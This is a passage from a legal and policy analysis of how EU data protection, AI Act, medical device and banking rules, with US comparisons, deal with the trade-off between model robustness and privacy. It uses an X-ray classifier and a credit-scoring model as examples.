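One item of this evidence comes close to revealing a trade-off. If a developer decided against training on anonymous or pseudonymised data, authorities should examine its reasons in view of the model's purpose. The developer could explain that removing identifying detail from the scans made the classifier less reliable on new scanners. The EDPB's list of documentation has no equivalent item for robustness lost to protect privacy. A developer could record its use of differential privacy as a strength without mentioning that it made the classifier easier to fool.

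When the EDPB writes about a model's "robustness" regarding anonymisation, it means resistance to identification, whereas in the AI Act the word means resistance to errors and faults. A developer that sends the same summary to a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority should define the word, or one of them may mistake a privacy result for a safety result.

### What the 2026 guidelines add

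The test for models relies on general guidance about anonymity, which the EDPB is now rewriting. The EDPB took comments on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to use the most recent guidance on anonymity, so the new criteria should apply to models too once they are final.

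The draft follows a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The X-ray classifier might be personal data for its developer, which still has the scans and the patients' details, and anonymous for a hospital that has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. The hospital can't treat the model as anonymous if it is likely to pass it on to someone who could identify people from it. A controller may instead ask only whether anybody could identify a person from the data. This is simpler and more cautious, but the controller may end up treating anonymous data as personal.

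Several parts of the draft make anonymity harder to claim. The EDPB warns controllers not to assume that nobody would be motivated to attack. It says a contract that forbids attacks can supplement technical measures but not replace them. It also expects AI agents to reduce the resources needed for attacks, and it recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If a developer uses up its whole margin on adversarial training, a model that is anonymous this year may leak personal data next year.

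Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. The data must not contain a unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual, nobody should be able to link it with other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis. The inference criterion will probably matter most for trained models, because they don't usually contain separate records.

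An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data under test, and couldn't have come from general knowledge or from data about the wider population. To check whether an inference relies on the data, the EDPB suggests that the controller apply the same process to the original data and to a copy without one person's records, then compare what someone could infer about that person from each result. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't depend on that person's records.

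An outsider might use the bank's model to guess a former customer's income. If the guess is just as accurate with a model trained without the customer's record, the outsider has learned how income relates to lending in general. The customer's own data has leaked if the guess is accurate only with the model trained on that record. Comparing the two models also detects membership inference. In the EDPB's example, someone infers from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belongs to a rowing club. Inferring in the same way that he attended an HIV clinic would be much more harmful.

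Running the comparison for every patient would mean retraining the classifier thousands of times. Training also involves chance, so a single pair of models might differ for reasons unrelated to the missing scan. In practice, a developer will have to test a sample of patients or use differential privacy, which is based on the same comparison.

Controllers would have to document the anonymisation process, including the tests, and keep that documentation. They should also not call data "anonymous" if someone could still identify people from it. A developer that advertises its classifier as anonymous would therefore need to recheck that claim after adversarial retraining.

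### Sensitive data and bias

Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB specifies how much privacy a controller may give up for robustness. EU legislators did legislate on another conflict, between privacy and non-discrimination. To find out whether the X-ray classifier misses pneumonia more often in one ethnic group, the provider needs to know the patients' ethnicity. Ethnicity, like health, is a special category of data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the original exception for bias, Article 10(5) of the AI Act, in light of this conflict.

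The Omnibus replaced that provision with Article 4a. Under the final text (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*), providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, could not do this effectively. According to *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia from a 2026 conference session, Article 4a also applies to deployers, and to AI systems and models other than high-risk systems.

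The word "strictly" was in dispute because the Commission's proposal of November 2025 required only that the processing be "necessary". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to restore the stricter standard. They supported the wider scope in principle, since uncorrected bias may harm more people than the processing does. But outside high-risk systems, they wanted the processing limited to cases where the bias could do sufficiently serious harm, and they asked for examples of systems that would qualify. They also thought the draft was unclear about whether other providers had to look for bias or were merely allowed to.

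The legislators put "strictly" back. Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels* that Geering, a privacy officer at the education company Blackboard, still thought "the balance isn't quite right yet".

Even so, Article 4a gives a provider far more guidance than it has on robustness. It identifies the aim that can justify a loss of privacy, the alternatives the provider must rule out, and the need for safeguards. The EDPB and EDPS add that data protection authorities would be the first to supervise such processing. A similar rule for adversarial training might allow a provider to accept more leakage only where this is strictly necessary to resist altered inputs and no other defence would work. The provider would then have to record why rounding the confidence scores or limiting queries was not enough.

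The analogy is limited because Article 4a governs whether a provider may use sensitive data at all, while the conflict between robustness and privacy is a matter of degree. Legislators would find it harder to specify the right balance. Article 4a also does not determine how much a model may reveal after the provider has used ethnicity data to correct it.

### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, which will be the next attempt to reconcile the two laws. The guidelines are late, and no draft had appeared by early December 2026. In November 2025 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, expected them early in 2026, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*. By March 2026 the plan was to publish a draft for consultation within months, without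 waiting for pending changes to the law, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*. In the summer Roccia thought a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

Pažereckaitė and colleagues list the planned topics as transparency, risk assessment, accountability along the supply chain, bias detection and decisions by AI. Security is not among them, although Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026) includes it in a map of where the two laws overlap. The omission matters here because adversarial training and membership inference both fall most naturally under security.

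The topics on risk assessment and accountability could still help. Some deployers, including banks that use credit-scoring models, must do a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. Roccia reports that the guidelines may let them combine it with the GDPR assessment in one document. Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told the conference that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help with accountability under the GDPR. If so, a good record of the trade-off could serve as evidence under both laws, and a developer would have less reason to describe privacy to one authority and robustness to the other.

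A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, may change the GDPR itself. It would write the holder-dependent definition of personal data into the law and make it easier to justify training AI on personal data. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early December.

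### Does anyone have to publish the trade-off?

The GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish a trade-off between privacy and robustness. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give people information including why they process the data, who receives it, and the logic of certain automated decisions. Neither article lists the choice of training method or the risk that an attack on the model would succeed.

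A patient of the HIV clinic could argue for more disclosure. Article 5 of the GDPR requires fair and transparent processing, and recital 39 adds that people should be made aware of the risks. The EDPB also suggests that authorities check what documentation a developer has given to deployers or data subjects about the remaining risks. A notice that the developer will use scans "to improve diagnosis" looks incomplete if the model might reveal who attended the clinic. This is a reasonable argument for disclosing the risk, though recitals aren't binding and the EDPB describes its list as an ideal. The argument for disclosing the trade-off is weaker, because the patient can understand the risk without knowing that the developer accepted it in return for better resistance to altered images.

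If a successful attack amounts to a personal data breach, the controller must normally notify the authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. They would learn that the model had leaked data, but not necessarily why it was vulnerable. The controller may never detect the attack, however, because membership inference can look like ordinary use of the classifier.

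## Rules for medical AI

Data protection law mainly protects the people whose scans trained the X-ray classifier, while medical device law mainly protects the people whose X-rays it reads. Two European Union device laws already apply. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), treats software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the IVDR, covers tests on samples from the body, including software that looks for cancer cells in images of tissue. The manufacturer under these laws will normally be the provider under the AI Act.

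Many of a manufacturer's duties depend on the device's risk class. The MDR has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa by default. It belongs in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Pneumonia can kill, so the manufacturer of the X-ray classifier would have to justify a lower class than III, perhaps by arguing that a radiologist also reads every image.

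### What the device rules require of software

Annex I of the MDR lists general safety and performance requirements. A device must perform as its manufacturer intends, and its risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so it needn't add a safeguard whose drawbacks for patients outweigh its benefits.

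Manufacturers must also design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Repeatability is a weaker property than robustness. A classifier that gives the same image the same score every time is repeatable, even if it fails on every image from a new scanner. That failure would count against its reliability or performance if the manufacturer intended the classifier to work with such scanners. Annex I doesn't mention deliberately altered inputs.

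The IVDR has almost the same rules for software but is more specific about performance. The manufacturer of the tissue software must demonstrate, among other things, its reproducibility, meaning how closely results agree when conditions such as the laboratory or the operator change. Reproducibility is closer to what machine learning researchers measure as robustness.

The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with information security as part of risk management. They must specify the hardware, network and security measures that the software needs. They must also protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended. Altering an X-ray could plausibly fall under this rule if the attacker had to break into the hospital's network to do it. The rule fits membership inference poorly, because the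 outsider who runs an old scan through the classifier may be authorised to use it, and the classifier still works as intended.

The instructions for use must state the device's performance characteristics and remaining risks. Hospitals can therefore expect some of this information even before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. As under the AI Act, though, the instructions needn't reveal any trade-off.

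### Where the conflict would appear in the risk file

The MDR requires a risk management system that covers a device's whole life. Most manufacturers follow the international standard ISO 14971. Under this standard, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk from each, decides which risks are unacceptable and chooses measures to control them. It must then check whether those measures have created new hazards or affected other risks. If the manufacturer has used adversarial training or differential privacy, this check should reveal any conflict between robustness and privacy.

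Suppose the manufacturer adopts differential privacy to protect the HIV clinic's patients, and the added noise reduces the number of pneumonia cases the classifier detects on images from new scanners from 90 in every 100 to 84. If hospitals use it on 20,000 such cases a year, it will miss 1,200 more of them. The manufacturer has to record this risk to patients' health in the file.

The manufacturer then has to weigh that risk against "the benefits to the patient". The noise protects the privacy of people who attended the clinic, most of whom will never have an X-ray read by this classifier. On a strict reading, their privacy does not count as a benefit. The manufacturer can still argue that the GDPR requires it to protect their data, but that legal duty is separate from the weighing of risks and benefits. An assessor might reasonably ask whether the manufacturer could have protected the data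 with less risk to the hospital's patients, for example by training on more scans.

If the manufacturer chooses adversarial training instead, the classifier becomes harder to fool but membership inference becomes easier. A thorough manufacturer could include this leak in the file as a risk to health. Annex I protects the health and safety of "other persons" as well as patients and users, and ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Exposure as HIV-positive can damage someone's health, since people have suffered violence or avoided treatment because of it. However, a less thorough manufacturer could call the leak a privacy matter and leave it to the data protection officer.

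The European Commission gives some support to the view that device law misses such cases. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise both device laws, notes that manufacturers do not report cybersecurity incidents that don't concern public health or patient safety, and the Commission calls this an important gap.

The risk file is thus likely to show where privacy measures reduce robustness, but it may well omit the privacy lost through robustness measures. The evidence that the European Data Protection Board wants from developers has the opposite weakness, because it focuses on how well a model resists attempts to identify people. A manufacturer could satisfy both regimes without documenting the whole trade-off in one place.

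Annex II of the MDR requires the technical documentation to include the benefit-risk analysis and the results of risk management. This is the closest device law comes to the AI Act's trade-off record, but the manufacturer has to show that the result is acceptable, not which requirement it relaxed to satisfy another.

### The public summary

Besides the instructions for use, Article 32 of the MDR requires a summary of safety and clinical performance for class III devices and implants, which anyone can read in Eudamed, the EU's device database. The summary covers the clinical evidence, the alternatives to the device and any remaining risks. Most diagnostic software is in class IIa or IIb, so most AI software under the MDR needs no summary.

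The IVDR's equivalent, Article 29, covers its two highest risk classes, C and D. Tests for diagnosing cancer are in class C, so the tissue software needs a summary while a typical X-ray classifier doesn't. This difference has no obvious justification in principle, since both can miss a fatal disease.

The Commission's proposal would narrow the duty to devices whose technical documentation an outside assessor must examine systematically. For most class C devices, assessors examine only a sample of the manufacturer's files. The effects would probably be as follows:

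| Device | Likely class | Summary required now | Summary under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier, with a radiologist checking | IIa or IIb | No | No |
| Software whose errors could directly cause death | III | Yes | Yes |
| Software that looks for cancer in tissue images | C | Yes | Probably not |

The European Commission would also drop the version for patients, which manufacturers must now write where relevant. Its stated reason is that the summaries are costly to produce and update.

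The summary required by Article 32 must list remaining risks, so a manufacturer that counted membership inference as a risk would have to mention it. But the summary doesn't have to explain design choices, so someone who read about a small remaining risk of identification would not learn that adversarial training had increased it. Eudamed also contains registration data on devices that need no summary. According to Mondaq, manufacturers had until 27 November 2026 to register devices already on the market. A registration identifies the device and its class but includes no test results for robustness or privacy.

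### One file for two laws

When the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products, the manufacturer of the X-ray classifier will have to satisfy them as well as the MDR. The official guidance on combining the two is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the EU's AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). The MDCG represents national authorities and is chaired by the Commission. The guidance isn't binding, but assessors are likely to follow it.

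As OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains, high-risk status under the AI Act doesn't change a device's class under device law. A manufacturer can build the AI Act's controls into its existing quality management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale rather than run a parallel system, provided it fully meets both sets of requirements.

A combined file could help with the problem described above. The manufacturer could record the 1,200 missed cases as a risk to patients under the MDR, describe the choice of differential privacy in the trade-off record, and cross-reference the two entries so that an assessor would see both. However, combining the files could lead a manufacturer used to device law to assume that its benefit-risk analysis already covers trade-offs. That analysis may exclude the clinic's patients, so it can't replace the trade-off record.

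Under certain conditions, the MDR exempts health institutions from most of its requirements for devices, including software, that they make and use in-house. Such a device needs no outside assessment, so it probably also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for products. The Commission now proposes to let one institution transfer an in-house device to another where patient safety or public health justifies it. Several hospitals could then use the same in-house classifier without anyone having to write a record of its trade-offs.

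### Should devices stay under the AI Act?

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. An AI system that is high-risk through a law in Section A must meet the Act's full requirements. For laws in Section B, only a few provisions of the Act apply, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it later makes rules under those laws. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, and the dispute is over whether to move them to Section B.

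Parliament backed the move on 26 March 2026 in its amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which passed by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules in parallel, and its position prevailed in the final agreement in May. Industrial AI did get an exemption after pressure from Germany, as the industry association MedTech Europe reports with evident frustration in *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

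MedTech Europe argues that the device laws already set rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In its view, a second set of obligations makes compliance more complex and may delay patients' access to new technology without raising the standard of protection. The association wants manufacturers to meet AI requirements through the device laws alone, so that nothing is checked twice. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* defends Parliament's version of the move against the charge of weakening protection. According to the association, requirements on robustness, transparency and human oversight would remain, and the specialised bodies that already assess medical devices would check them.

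Health Action International, a non-profit organisation that works on access to medicines, opposed Parliament's amendments in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, two days before the vote. The paper makes four arguments:

- Hospitals already use medical AI, but the safeguards would depend on later rules with no guaranteed date or content.
- Device law assesses safety and performance, and doesn't fully address problems such as biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results between groups of patients.
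- The AI Act gives duties to hospitals that use AI, while device law is mostly about manufacturers.
- The move would scatter AI rules across separate laws, which could itself cause delay and legal uncertainty.

The complaint about duplication is only partly justified. MDCG 2025-6 lets manufacturers keep one file, and the Omnibus gives the Commission power to remove requirements that device law already covers. But manufacturers still have to follow two laws, with two sets of definitions and eventually two sets of standards. According to European Commission figures, small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the industry, and most of them have fewer than 50 employees.

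MedTech Europe's argument is reasonable for robustness, because the MDR already treats a classifier's failure on a new scanner as a failure of performance. It is much less convincing for the privacy of training data. Health Action International doesn't discuss leaks from models, but its second argument applies especially to them, because an assessment of benefits to patients can overlook people who appear only in the training data. The third argument also matters, because if the safest arrangement is for the hospital to hide exact confidence scores from outside users, a law that obliges the hospital to follow the instructions helps.

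### What the move would do to the trade-off record

The issue came up again because the Commission had separately made the same proposal in its revision of the device laws, COM(2025) 1023 of 16 December 2025. The revision would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, which raises the question of what would happen to the high-risk requirements.

Lawyers disagree with at least one group of researchers about whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements would still apply directly to medical devices. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026), in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*, conclude that these requirements, set out in Chapter III, would no longer apply directly and that the Commission would have to create equivalents within device law. St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, count compliance with Articles 8 to 15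 among the provisions that remain. Kaufmann and colleagues seem to be right that the requirements would not apply directly. The Act doesn't include Articles 8 to 15 among the provisions that apply to Section B products, and only requires the Commission to consider them when it writes later rules.

Even Kaufmann and colleagues may be too optimistic about those later rules. Recital 23 of the proposal says the Commission "may" lay down specific AI requirements "where needed". If it does, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, but that does not commit it to reproducing them.

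The trade-off clause in Annex IV is the only provision in EU law that explicitly requires a provider to document trade-offs. It depends on Article 11, one of the requirements that would cease to apply directly to medical devices if the move succeeds. The manufacturer of the X-ray classifier would then have no duty to keep a trade-off record until the Commission added that duty to device law, which it might never do. The benefit-risk analysis would remain, with the limits already described, and the GDPR would continue to apply.

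The Commission could easily prevent this by copying one clause of Annex IV into its later rules. But officials tasked with simplifying device law have little incentive to add a documentation duty, especially one the industry has not asked for.

Some manufacturers could avoid having to record trade-offs even if the MDR stays in Section A, because the Commission also proposes to put some software in lower risk classes. A device moved down to class I would normally need no outside assessment, and without one it would not be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act.

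The Commission's power under the Omnibus to limit duplicate requirements is less of a threat to the trade-off record, because the Commission can use it only where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission could argue that the benefit-risk analysis is equivalent, but it would have to explain how an analysis of benefits to hospital patients protects people who attended the HIV clinic.

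Some of the proposal's other changes would help. It would mention cybersecurity explicitly in the safety requirements of both device laws. Manufacturers would have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents even when no patient's health was at risk. If a manufacturer noticed a serious leak of training data, it might then have to report the leak to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Assessors of AI devices would also need the AI expertise that the AI Act requires.

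But those assessors would read fewer files. For devices in classes IIa and IIb other than implants, they would examine the documentation of one representative device per category or group, and look at further files later only if there was cause for concern. A manufacturer with ten imaging products might submit the file for a classifier trained on public data, and nobody outside the company would examine the file for the one trained on the clinic's scans.

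The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment of the proposal because it judged one unnecessary for targeted simplification measures. It instead published a paper on costs and evidence, which estimates savings of more than €3 billion a year across the whole reform. Skipping the assessment may be fair for rules about repackaging, but it is harder to accept for removing AI devices from the main part of the AI Act, where the question is what protection would be lost.

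### How far the proposal has come

The proposal is not yet law. On 5 June 2026, the Cypriot presidency of the Council presented a progress report. According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, member states supported the aims of simplification and innovation but were still examining the text.

Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The warning suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. The association has an interest in the number of checks because some of its members earn money by assessing devices,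 but its concern may still be valid.

The full Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text. Parliament has already voted for the move once, so the Council is more likely to resist, having insisted on parallel rules only months earlier. If the reform takes effect before 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to products, medical devices might never come under the Annex IV duty.

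Manufacturers have to decide now whether to prepare for rules that may not take effect. St John Lynch and colleagues, drawing partly on an industry event in Ireland in March 2026, found widespread confusion, and some manufacturers reported that they had stopped work on complying with the AI Act altogether. Stopping is understandable but risky, because the existing law will apply in 2028 unless legislators change it. A manufacturer that has not recorded why it chose adversarial training may struggle to reconstruct its reasons two years later.

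### How the United States compares

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, deals with AI mainly through guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025, recommends what manufacturers should submit before selling an AI device. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, the draft covers threats to both robustness and privacy, including altered inputs, model inversion and data leakage. It doesn't recommend that manufacturers explain how a defence against one threat affected the device's vulnerability to another.

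The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, finalized in its current version in June 2025, has more legal force behind it because a US statute requires manufacturers of connected devices to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities. It includes confidentiality among its security objectives and recommends managing security risks separately from safety risks, since some security harms fall outside the FDA's assessment of safety and effectiveness. This makes manufacturers less likely to overlook privacy. But if separate teams keep the security and safety files, a trade-off between security and safety could be missing from both, and the guidance has no equivalent of the Annex IV clause to reveal it.

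The American rule most relevant to disclosure is HTI-1, a 2024 rule on health records software. Developers who want federal certification for such software must give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it, covering details such as the tool's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. They must also analyse risks to eight characteristics, including robustness, security and privacy, and publish a summary of how they manage those risks.

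HTI-1 comes closer to public disclosure than anything in EU device law. A developer that wrote carefully about each characteristic on the rule's list would probably notice that robustness and privacy conflict. But the rule doesn't require the developer to discuss the conflict, and a summary with a separate paragraph on each characteristic could satisfy it. The rule also applies only to tools that come with certified records software, so it usually wouldn't cover an X-ray classifier sold separately.

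In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation of health software, and took comments until February 2026. Under the proposal, hospitals would have to obtain the information by contract, much as European hospitals must if they want a provider's reasons for a trade-off. Large hospital groups could probably insist on it, but rural clinics would probably lack the bargaining power.

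HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, governs the records that a hospital shares with a developer. The hospital can share them freely once it has de-identified them in one of two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, such as names and most dates, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have an expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small.

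Neither method addresses what a model might reveal after training. Suppose the HIV clinic removed every name before it released its scans. The outsider in the earlier example already has a patient's old scan and knows whose it is, so if membership inference works, the outsider still learns that the patient attended the clinic. The European Data Protection Board's test would cover this attack because the test applies to the model as well as to the data.

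The health department's guidance on HIPAA acknowledges one trade-off, which is that de-identification removes information and may make the data less useful. For instance, a developer's classifier might perform badly on older patients because the hospital that supplied the training data had grouped everyone over 89 into a single category. HIPAA doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer how much information was lost, or the developer to tell anyone how the loss affected the model.

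## Rules for AI in banking and insurance

Unlike the manufacturer of the X-ray classifier, the bank with the credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance with the AI Act. But a financial supervisor already oversees the bank, and financial law has long required banks to test and document many of their models. A bank can therefore reasonably expect this work to meet much of what the AI Act requires for ordinary model errors. It is much less reasonable to expect this for deliberately altered inputs and leaks of training data.

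### Which financial systems are high-risk

Besides scoring people's credit, Annex III of the AI Act lists one other financial use, which is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Many similar systems fall outside the list:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an individual gets a loan | Yes |
| Scoring a company that applies for a loan | No, the rule covers only natural persons |
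| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act makes an exception |
| Calculating how much capital a bank must hold | No, according to recital 58 |
| Pricing an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing car insurance | No, the Act doesn't list it |

The exclusion for capital calculations covers fewer models than it appears to. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital must also use the resulting ratings when they approve loans, so the same model is often used for both. If that model scores individuals, its use in loan decisions makes it high-risk.

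The exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk will rarely help a bank, because it doesn't cover systems that profile people. A credit-scoring model that uses an applicant's income and spending is profiling that applicant.

### The European Banking Authority's mapping

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is the EU agency that writes common guidance for bank supervisors. In November 2025 it published a comparison of the AI Act with existing law for banks and payment firms, and it reported the results in a letter to the European Commission, as Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* describes. The comparison concentrates on credit scoring. It divides the Act's requirements into three groups, according to how much use a bank can make of its existing compliance work:

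- Some requirements a bank meets by following financial law. For example, the Act accepts a bank's compliance with rules on internal governance in place of most of its own rules on quality management.
- Others a bank must meet in full but can build into procedures it already has. It can combine risk management under Article 9 with its existing risk management.
- For the rest, the Act offers no shortcut, although financial law contains something comparable. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, belongs here.

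A bank can therefore keep its trade-off record in the same files as its other model documentation, but it still has to write one. It also has to show that its model satisfies Article 15, even if the model complies with financial law.

The EBA found "no significant contradictions" between the two sets of rules and saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones. The trade publication Vixio, in *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* (2025), interpreted this as preparing the way for coordinated supervision. The law firm Hogan Lovells is more cautious, warning in *AI regulation in financial services* that a lack of contradictions doesn't mean the two fit together seamlessly.

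The caution is justified, because two laws can be free of contradictions even when one has no rule on the subject. They contradict each other only when nobody can obey both, and nothing in banking law stops a bank from testing its model against membership inference. For Article 15, the EBA points to capital rules on validating models, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) on IT risk, and its own guidelines on lending. Do any of these deal with altered inputs or leaks from a trained model?

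### What robustness means in the capital rules

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their loans. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), a bank with its supervisor's permission can use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital it needs. Article 174 requires the models to predict well, use representative data and go through regular validation, which includes monitoring their performance and stability. Under Article 185, the bank must compare the default rate it predicted for each grade of borrower with the actual rate.

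Article 185 applies the word "robust" to the bank's systems for validating its estimates. The bank must show that the estimates themselves are accurate and consistent. This is useful evidence about accidental failures. If defaults rise with interest rates and the model doesn't predict the increase, comparing its estimates with actual defaults will eventually reveal the problem.

Comparing predicted with actual defaults is a poor way to detect deliberate manipulation. Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 people in a grade with a predicted default rate of 2%, so it expects 200 defaults. A hundred of them reached that grade by keeping borrowed money in their accounts for a month, and their true default rate is 12%. This raises the expected total to 210. Even if borrowers default independently of each other, chance alone will move the total by 14 or more about a third of the time, so the bank wouldn't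 notice the extra 10. If 2,000 borrowers used the trick, expected defaults would double to 400 and the bank would notice, but only after lending them the money.

Default rates don't measure leakage, so a model could reveal the income of every former customer and still pass each of these comparisons.

The capital rules also affect the trade-off indirectly, mostly favouring robustness over privacy. Banks must base their estimates of default on at least five years of history. Longer histories help make a model robust to changes in interest rates, but they also mean keeping records of people who repaid their loans years ago. The CRR doesn't require the bank to train a complex model on each of those records, and for some purposes it could use average default rates instead. A bank that cites the CRR to justify training on individual records should have to explain why averages wouldn't be enough.

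Banks must also add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, with a larger margin when the likely error is larger. Suppose a bank estimates a default rate of 2% and adds a margin of 0.2 percentage points. It then adopts differential privacy, and the added noise makes the estimate less certain, so the margin grows to 0.4 points. The bank will usually need more capital, and its capital requirement isn't reduced for protecting its former customers' privacy. Under the CRR, it therefore has a financial reason to use as little noise as it can.

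Adversarial training could be expensive for the same reason if it made the model less accurate on honest applicants. But a bank that prevents manipulation at least avoids some bad loans, while most of the benefit of privacy goes to other people.

### IT security and lending standards

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to protect the integrity and confidentiality of their data, test their IT systems and report major incidents. It doesn't mention membership inference or inputs that fool a model, but its definition of IT risk includes threats to the security of any tool or process that depends on technology, such as a credit-scoring model. If an outsider used that model to work out former customers' incomes, the bank would have failed to keep their data confidential, so DORA plausibly covers such leaks.

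DORA covers only some kinds of altered input. It covers a hacker changing applicants' records in the bank's database, because this attacks the integrity of the bank's data. An applicant who keeps borrowed money in an account for a month can mislead the model just as badly, but it would be hard to call this a security incident, because nothing in the bank's systems has been changed and every figure the model receives is true.

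The tests DORA lists include vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. Institutions that their authorities select must also undergo a more demanding test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems. The testers could try membership inference, but DORA doesn't expressly require it. They may not think of it, because penetration testers look for ways to gain unauthorized access, while membership inference may need only an ordinary user's access.

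The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring are closest to Article 15 in their wording. Under these guidelines, lenders that use automated models should ensure the "robustness and resilience" of the inputs and outputs. The guidelines don't define these words, but the surrounding text is about data quality, bias and checking predictions against results, which suggests that they mean ordinary reliability. Still, an input that applicants can easily manipulate is hardly robust, so a supervisor could reasonably ask how the bank deals with manipulation. The guidelines contain no comparable wording about what a finished model reveals.

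A bank might respond by asking applicants for six months of account statements instead of one, which would make the borrowed money easy to spot. It would hold five more months of each applicant's spending, and if it trained its next model on those statements, the model could leak more. The bank would have reduced applicants' privacy to gain robustness, without changing its training method.

None of these rules expressly covers inputs designed to fool a model or leaks from a trained model. The EBA's finding about contradictions is correct, but a bank that treated the mapping as a checklist could attach its validation report and penetration test and believe it had satisfied Article 15. The EBA could reduce this risk with a small change to the lending guidelines that defines "robustness and resilience".

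### The ECB's expectations for machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has written more specifically about machine learning. On 28 July 2025 it published a revised guide to the internal models that banks use for credit, market and counterparty risk. The ECB added a section on machine learning because banks had asked for clarification. The section is meant to ensure that machine learning models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The consultancy Management Solutions (2025) describes the section as the ECB's first comprehensive expectations on machine learning. A later revision of the guide keeps these expectations, according to the consultancy's *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

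Both aims affect attacks, although neither is about them. The ECB's expectation that banks justify complex models may protect privacy as a side effect. A bank that can't justify a complex model will probably use a simpler one, which is less likely to memorise individual customers' data.

It may be less helpful for adversarial robustness. Models that resist altered inputs often need to be larger than models that are accurate only on ordinary ones. If a supervisor judges performance only by how well a model predicts defaults, the extra size will look like complexity without a benefit. A bank in this position should argue that resistance to manipulation is part of performance, and support this with test results.

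Banks may not be well prepared for questions about their training data. According to Linklaters, the ECB found only a few banks that effectively applied data management standards and adjusted them to AI models. A bank that doesn't know exactly which customers' records went into a model can't properly test the model for membership inference.

### What supervisors and the public learn

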